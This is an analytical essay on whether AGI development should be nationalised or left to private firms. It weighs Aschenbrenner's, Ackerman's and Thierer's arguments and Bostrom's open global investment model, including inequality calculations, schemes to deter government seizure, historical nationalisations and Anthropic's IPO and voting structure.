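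The Genesis Mission is a state programme, because officials choose its goals and pay for most of it, but it is not a state AGI programme. The government has very good laboratories, but it is closer to a customer because it depends on private companies for the most capable general models. The mission could become an AGI programme, since Trump's order provides for large-scale model training, security vetting and the protection of classified data, all of which an AGI project would need. A president who wanted such a project could start with the Genesis platform, but would first have to persuade Congress to pay several hundred times as much.

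### The case for public control

Supporters of public control often begin with democratic authority. Voters choose who commands the armed forces, and Aschenbrenner argues that a chief executive should not command what may be the most powerful weapon ever made. American companies build parts of nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. He would rather trust the courts, laws and customs that have restrained the US government for over two centuries than the special boards of AI companies. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back in charge within a week.

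This is a good argument against leaving such power to one person. It supports a state project only if the courts and Congress could supervise it. They had very little influence over the Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the most important officials this time. He also says the government should have the role whichever administration is in office, which is a lot to accept. A supporter of public control should imagine the project under the president they trust least.

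Safety is another reason for government to take over AGI development. A company that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor that does not. Aschenbrenner imagines ambiguous safety test results that might justify delaying the next training run by three months, and thinks someone with public authority should make that choice. A government does not need the revenue from a new model, so it could wait more easily. But it might be just as reluctant to delay if China could catch up, and Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident a government project would be competent.

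Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argues for nationalisation from the left. His column of October 30, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026), calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. He points out that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and still works on it. If developers believe such figures, the public has a strong claim to a say in whether they continue. Ackerman thinks developers who don't believe them are deceiving investors, which would also give the public little reason to trust them.

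Some readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout, and one reminded him that France had paid owners heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman replies that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. This would not work under present law, because the Act's requisition power has lapsed and the Constitution requires compensation. A lawful takeover would cost far more, which also makes it a less attractive way to punish the owners.

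Some executives have discussed the idea as well. In early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory". His remark is more interesting than an outsider's because a state project would threaten his position. But it committed him to nothing, and he did not ask the government to take over OpenAI.

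Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, predicted that AI companies would provoke nationalisation if they took people's office jobs while refusing to work with the armed forces. Palantir sells software to the armed forces, so he has an interest in persuading other companies to cooperate. Still, he identifies a political route to nationalisation that Aschenbrenner mostly ignores. Voters who lose their jobs might support a takeover even if military leaders were content to contract with the companies.

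### The case against

Adam Thierer argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth. This history is a reason to be suspicious of the latest call, because the United States did well from leaving computers and the internet mostly to private firms. But it cannot settle the question, because people also called for public control of the atomic bomb, and few now think that Congress should have left the bomb to the market.

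Forethought's main objection to a single state project is that it would concentrate power. How much weight this objection deserves depends partly on how one compares that danger with others. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI escaping human control below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent might reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship in exchange for a project that could halt development. Those who see dictatorship as the main danger would want to keep several developers.

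Forethought also mentions a compromise in which companies remain separate but need approval from a central body before they train a much more capable model. This would give the public a veto over the most dangerous step without making officials responsible for building AGI. The body would still need staff who understood the models and would have to resist the companies' lobbying. But if the body failed, there would still be other developers and experts, unlike if a monopoly failed.

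Government competence is a practical concern even for people who favour public control. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was in 1940, when Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his research on chain reactions. Annual budgeting is a more ordinary difficulty. In late November 2026 the Genesis Mission was running on a temporary budget that kept spending at the previous year's level, and Congress had less than two weeks after its return to agree on a new one. Universities can tolerate this uncertainty, but a project that had to order chips and power stations years ahead would need the kind of long-term contracts that the US-China commission proposed.

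Aschenbrenner proposes keeping private companies involved. He points out that Boeing built the B-29 bomber, which cost more than the atomic bomb, and later used its experience with military jets to make the 707 airliner. He expects companies to sell civilian uses of superintelligence once the most dangerous period is over. Boeing remained a private company with other customers throughout, so its example supports using AI companies as contractors much more strongly than it supports merging them.

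A national project would also give most of the people it affected no say in it. Even a perfectly democratic American project would give no vote to the 96 per cent of people who live outside the United States. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 partly showed how this could affect them. A private company can treat foreigners badly too, but it normally wants their money, and foreigners can buy its shares.

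Aschenbrenner would bring close allies into the project, on the model of the 1943 Quebec Agreement. He would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted limits on dangerous uses. This would be much better than excluding everyone. But the Quebec Agreement did not stop Congress from shutting Britain out three years later, and countries that had given up their own projects would have even less to bargain with if a later American government changed its mind.

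## Open investment as a protection against seizure

Foreigners who doubt that an American government project would keep its promises could try to buy a share of the technology instead. Bostrom's 2025 proposal, open global investment (OGI), builds on this idea. Companies would develop AGI, and people and governments anywhere in the world could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them.

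Bostrom thinks the present arrangement is already fairly close to the open investment model, so anyone who likes the model has a reason to resist nationalisation. In a later version of the paper, he adds that he is not strongly convinced of the model and mainly wants people to be able to compare it with the alternatives.

### How the model would work

His fullest example is an American company called AGI Corp, whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each. Shares with ten votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI, and founders and other important parties could hold shares with a thousand votes. The United States could offer a country the right to buy more votes in return for its help with export controls on chips. Even rivals such as China could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. Ideally, charities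 that aim to benefit all of humanity would own a significant part of the company.

The government would keep its power to block dangerous products. It would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom would like these promises to be written into laws and treaties, but thinks regular statements of support from political leaders would be better than nothing.

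He has three reasons for relying on shares. Courts already know how to protect them, whereas a new international body would have to earn people's trust. Powerful people who own shares have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. The companies and their investors might accept the plan, because it leaves them in business.

Bostrom also hopes that rival countries would feel less need to race if they owned part of the leading company. Part-ownership could reassure a government that mainly fears missing out on the profits, but it would do little for one that fears American military power, since a Chinese fund with 20 per cent of the shares would receive dividends but not the model's weights. Bostrom accepts that rivals would keep their own projects and claims only that they might pursue them less urgently.

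### One company or several

Bostrom describes one version of the model with a single leading company and another with several, and does not choose between them. The argument for a single company is that it could pause at a dangerous moment without a competitor overtaking it. Selling its shares widely would not remove its competitors, so the government would have to remove them. It could refuse licences to every other developer, restrict their access to chips, or promise not to enforce antitrust law if AGI Corp buys them. It could also press other countries to ban their own projects.

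The version with one company would therefore be a centralised project with private shareholders. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also proposes a monopoly, but one held by a group of governments. The private version depends on respect for property, yet it would begin by destroying much of the value of the other companies. Their investors would want compensation, and AGI Corp's investors might wonder whether the government would later treat them the same way.

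With several companies, the government would not need to suppress anyone, and investors could buy shares in all of them in case one came to dominate. Seizing one company would also achieve less, because its staff and customers could go to the others.

### Whether open shares would be fairer

Bostrom compares the two approaches with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. To calculate it, line people up from poorest to richest and plot the share of the total that the poorest 10 per cent hold, then the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. The result is the Lorenz curve. If *B* is the area under the curve, the coefficient is:

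*G* = 1 − 2*B*

Suppose the United States nationalised AGI and every American had an equal stake. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8 per cent and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it would be a triangle:

*B* = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, so *G* = 1 − 0.042 = 0.958

The Gini coefficient for global wealth is about 0.89. No standard database precisely measures the coefficient for stock ownership, which Bostrom estimates at 0.90 to 0.92. He concludes that open investment would probably spread both profits and influence more equally than an American government project.

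A coefficient of 0.91 is equivalent to 9 per cent of the world's people owning all the shares equally, so open investment would spread ownership roughly twice as broadly as the American project but still leave out most of humanity. The figure holds only if AGI shares are distributed like other shares, and founders and early investors usually own much more of a young company.

The conclusion about influence is weaker, because a claim on profits does not by itself give control. Suppose seven founders held 50.1 per cent of the votes in an AGI company and the remaining votes were distributed like stock ownership worldwide. The coefficient for votes would be 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.955, almost the same as for the American project. This figure understates the founders' power, because they could win every ordinary vote by voting together. Many small investors also leave voting to fund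 managers. Bostrom notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies, and compares them to elected representatives. But savers often choose a fund for its low fees, without knowing how it votes.

An American project could also share its benefits abroad. If it divided a fraction *s* of them equally among everyone in the world and the rest equally among Americans, the coefficient would be 0.958 × (1 − *s*). Sharing 5 per cent this way would be enough to lower the coefficient to that of the stock market.

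| Distribution | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| American project, with equal stakes for Americans | 0.96 |
| Votes in a company whose seven founders hold 50.1% | 0.96 |
| Global stock ownership, Bostrom's estimate | 0.90–0.92 |
| American project that gives 5% of its benefits to everyone equally | 0.91 |
| Global wealth | 0.89 |

Bostrom could reply that a government which had just nationalised AGI might never share anything, whereas shareholders at least have a legal right to their dividends. This is a good reason to prefer shares to government promises. He also expects taxes on the companies and their shareholders to spread the benefits further, but concedes that most of the tax on a company's profits would normally go to the country where it is incorporated.

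### Ways to deter a seizure

#### Influential shareholders

Companies that build in countries with unreliable courts sometimes take on prominent local families as partners for protection. Bostrom hopes that political and business leaders with shares in AGI companies would similarly protect those companies. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts, but an AGI company would have fewer jobs to offer, and voters might blame it for jobs lost to AI. He would therefore like pension funds and governments to own some of the shares, so that the public also benefits.

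Rich shareholders have a strong reason to fight confiscation but much less reason to fight a takeover that pays them well. AT&T's owners accepted government control in 1918 in return for a guaranteed income. Powerful investors also did not prevent government action against Anthropic in 2026. Amazon and Google already had large stakes when Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February and the Commerce Department restricted two of them in June. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the department later lifted its restrictions. The investors may have helped with that.

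#### Treaties and property rights

Bostrom argues in the later version that ordinary property rights protect foreigners better than American treaties do, because Congress can override a treaty by passing a newer law. In 1868, for example, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux by treaty, but after prospectors found gold there, the army seized the land in 1876 and 1877. The Constitution, by contrast, requires compensation for seized property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it in American courts.

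The Sioux eventually won compensation under the same constitutional rule. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Foreign shareholders in an AGI company could be in a similar position. A country that had invested to influence the technology would not be satisfied with compensation, especially if it came years later.

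Compensation is not certain either. Until 1933 the US government promised to pay its bondholders in gold. Congress cancelled the promise, and in 1935 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a bondholder could recover nothing, although most of the justices thought the cancellation was unlawful. The president can also freeze foreigners' assets in an emergency. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. China would probably expect its shares in an American AGI company to be frozen in a war over Taiwan, which is when it would most want to influence the company.

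#### Assets in several countries

A company could keep some of its data centres abroad and let a foreign subsidiary own its patents or model weights. Its home government would then know that a seizure would not capture everything. This works best for assets that cannot be copied, such as data centres. A government that only wanted the weights would need to seize just one copy at home. Anything kept abroad, including copies of the weights, would also be within reach of another government.

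The home government could also stop the weights from leaving the country. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced models. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration dropped the rule, but a later president could bring it back.

#### Foreign key-holders

Bostrom's most original proposal would make data centres in the United States depend on continuing foreign consent. Each of *M* countries would use a secret key to sign regular messages, and the data centres would run only while they received valid messages from at least *N* countries. They would stop if *M* − *N* + 1 countries withheld their messages. This is better than a switch that waits for a shutdown signal, because soldiers could not keep the machines running by cutting the cable.

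Suppose there are nine key-holders. In any period, each has a 5 per cent chance of failing to send its message by mistake. After an American seizure, each has a 60 per cent chance of being brave enough to stay silent. If they act independently, the results depend heavily on *N*:

| Messages needed | Countries needed to stop the data centres | Chance of an accidental stop | Chance of a stop after a seizure |
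|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.8% | 97% |
| 4 | 6 | About 1 in a million | 48% |

Bostrom suggests that two thirds of the key-holders should be able to stop the data centres, as in the bottom row. That makes accidents very rare but leaves the United States an even chance of getting away with a seizure. If the silence of only three countries were enough, a seizure would be deterred much better, but those three could also shut down an important part of the American economy over a trade dispute. In practice the countries would not act independently. They might agree on a joint response, or the United States might threaten them all at once.

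The scheme also needs chips that cannot run without the messages. A government that had copied the weights could move them to ordinary chips, and one that planned a seizure could quietly buy ordinary chips in advance. The United States would also have to agree to install the system, and most members of Congress would probably refuse to let foreign governments switch off American data centres.

### What happened to oil and copper companies

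Bostrom suggests learning from oil and mining companies, which have long invested in countries that might seize their property. Their record is mixed.

In March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas took over the foreign oil companies in Mexico after they defied a court ruling on pay. Most of the property belonged to American and British companies with powerful shareholders. The companies organised a boycott, so Mexico sold oil to Germany and Italy. President Roosevelt wanted a friendly neighbour as war approached and did not force Mexico to return the oilfields. In 1942 experts for the two governments valued the main American claims at about $24 million, far less than the companies wanted. The owners' influence therefore helped them get some compensation but did not get their property back.

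Iran found it much harder to use what it took. When it nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, it gained the wells and the huge refinery at Abadan, but foreigners controlled the tankers and access to most of the customers. Production fell from 242 million barrels in 1950 to less than 11 million in 1952, while other countries increased theirs. In 1954, after a coup that Britain and the United States supported, Iran accepted a deal under which it formally owned the industry but a group of Western companies ran it. The British company, which had previously owned the whole business, received 40 per cent of that group.

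Spreading assets across countries protected Anglo-Iranian because Iran could not replace the assets held abroad. The United States would already have most of what it needed to use a seized AGI company, including customers, engineers and data centres. Its main weakness would be its dependence on Taiwan for new chips. Countries that want to deter an American seizure should therefore care more about controlling the chip supply than about hosting a few data centres.

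The American company Kennecott prepared more carefully than most for the possible seizure of its Chilean copper mine, El Teniente, by giving others a stake in it. In the 1960s it sold 51 per cent of the mine to Chile and raised money from banks and customers in Europe and Japan against future sales. Chile's Congress still voted unanimously to nationalise the mine in 1971. President Salvador Allende then deducted past "excess profits" from the compensation, which left nothing for Kennecott's shares, though Chile agreed to repay loans for the mine. The military government that overthrew Allende settled with the company in 1974. Kennecott's foreign partners improved its bargaining position but did not prevent the seizure.

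#### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" to explain why companies in this position tend to lose power over time. Before a company builds a mine, it can go elsewhere, so the host country has to offer good terms. Once the company has spent the money, it cannot take the mine away.

Suppose a mine will earn $300 million a year after running costs, and the company needs $150 million of that to justify building it. Before the mine is built, the host country can demand at most $150 million a year. Once it is built, the country can demand nearly $300 million, because the company still does better by staying than by abandoning the mine. The initial risk of the project has also passed by then, so terms that once seemed reasonable can seem too generous to foreigners.

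An AI company can delay this loss of power as long as it has to keep investing. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with less than $70 billion due within a year. A government that seized the company now would scare off investors who have not yet provided much of the money, and would need its staff to build the next model.

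AGI could end that dependence quickly. If the system could do the research itself and earn enough to pay for new data centres, the government would no longer need the company's scientists or investors. A promise not to seize the company would therefore be hardest to keep once AGI exists, which is when investors would most need it.

### Regulation, foreign buyers and haste

Devices that deter seizure could also obstruct legitimate regulation. If they had been in place when the Commerce Department issued its order against foreign users in June 2026, foreign key-holders might have called the order a breach of the agreement and threatened to shut down the data centres. American officials would have called it a security measure, which Bostrom's model allows. The agreement would have to specify who decides such disputes, and a court or arbitrator might take months to rule on a matter the government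 had to settle within hours.

Investment treaties have hindered regulation before. In 2011 the tobacco company Philip Morris used one to challenge Australia's law on plain cigarette packets. The company lost in 2015, but New Zealand had delayed a similar law to wait for the result. A promise that covered only the transfer of ownership or control would leave regulators freer, but a hostile government could then ruin a company through regulation without formally seizing it.

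Host governments may also refuse foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block a foreign purchase or limit the buyer's votes and access to information. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. A Chinese investor would reasonably doubt a promise that AGI shares would be treated differently.

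Shareholders may prefer speed to safety, and people with a financial stake in a company can defeat directors who have the legal power to ignore them. This happened at OpenAI in November 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable shares pressed the board to bring back Sam Altman after it had dismissed him. The episode does not prove that investors overruled a safety decision, because the board had not shown that it acted for safety reasons.

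### How readers answered the proposal

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, commented on the version posted to LessWrong, an internet forum. He objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who, in his view, had made the world less safe. He wrote that he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to encourage another AI company. Bostrom replied that society should be slow to confiscate from people who had followed the existing rules, but that governments could still tax very large fortunes more heavily, as long as the rate did not approach 100 per cent.

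Taxing profits would address part of the complaint, but it would not reduce the founders' voting power. Another reader wanted to dilute existing shareholders so that a few early ones could not control the company. That would spread power more widely, but it would also shrink the founders' stakes, which the model is meant to protect.

Another objection was that profit can corrupt a company, as it did in the tobacco industry, and that a company's leaders can use it for their own ends. Bostrom answered that officials also misuse their positions. He added that under his model both the company and the government can veto a dangerous step, while in a government project only the government can. This is one of the best arguments for private ownership. But the vetoes help only if the two sides judge independently, and they would not stop a president and a chief executive who wanted to seize power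 together.

One reader pointed out that China has weaker property rights and more political interference, so the model would not work as well there. Bostrom replied that this made a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. His reply is true by definition, because he counts a project as OGI only if investors have reasonable protection. But it also means the model has little to offer if the leading company is Chinese.

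Others wanted to stop AGI altogether. Bostrom agreed that his model would not suit them, because it compares ways of developing AGI and does not address whether anyone should develop it.

### How close the AI companies come

Bostrom noted in 2025 that AI companies could still raise enough from private investors, but that fewer investors would be able to fund them as costs rose into the hundreds of billions. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

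The listing moved Anthropic closer to the model in one respect, because anyone who can trade on Nasdaq can now own part of it. Its earlier foreign investors included Singapore's state fund GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* also lists the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix as backers.

But the company sold only about 980 million shares, roughly 7 per cent of the total. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reports that up to a fifth of these were meant for individual investors, which would be about 1.5 per cent of the company. The offer price was $83 and the first trade was at $111.50, so people who had to buy on the open market paid about a third more. Most of the gains so far have gone to insiders. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) values each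 founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the employees' combined holdings at $232 billion.

Anthropic's voting rules are much further from the model. Its seven founders together own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, or about 9 per cent of the company once options are counted, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But they also hold a special share that outvotes all other shareholders on general matters. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share's voting weight adjusts whenever the company issues new voting shares, so no investor can catch up by buying more. A majority of the founders decides how to cast its votes, so Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. The arrangement begins to end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days.

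According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic's strategic partners may receive shares that normally carry no vote. Bostrom accepts separating votes from profits, but would ideally distribute both widely. A foreign government that bought Anthropic's shares would get the profits he promises but almost none of the influence.

| Company | Can the public buy shares? | Who holds most of the control |
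|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Founders, with 50.1% of general votes, and a trust that elects four of seven directors |
| Alphabet | Yes | Founders and other leaders, whose shares carry ten votes each |
| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 13% of the shares and 61% of the votes |
| OpenAI | Not yet | A nonprofit with 26% of the shares, which appoints the whole board |
| xAI | Through its parent, SpaceX | Elon Musk |

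The figures for Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI come from Porcaro. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Musk's power at SpaceX with Anthropic's arrangement, which divides control among seven people.

Concentrated voting power has a safety advantage because shareholders who want faster releases cannot replace the board. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The trust that elects most of the directors is supposed to help him or his successors keep that promise, but the founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might unite against the trust in a dispute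 over delaying a model. His concern is reasonable because both groups now have a great deal of money at stake.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic will elect its directors in three groups for three-year terms once most of its founders have left. This would slow down a hostile buyer, who would have to win more than one election to replace most of the directors that shareholders elect, but a government could still dismiss them all at once if a law allowed it.

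No American law or treaty specifically commits the government not to seize AI companies, and no company is known to have given foreign governments a way to stop its data centres. Trump's reported refusal to nationalise the leading companies is the weakest kind of pledge Bostrom considers, and a successor could ignore it. If Anthropic's votes were spread as widely as Bostrom wants, the government could not gain control by taking just two special shares, and would have to pay many owners instead.
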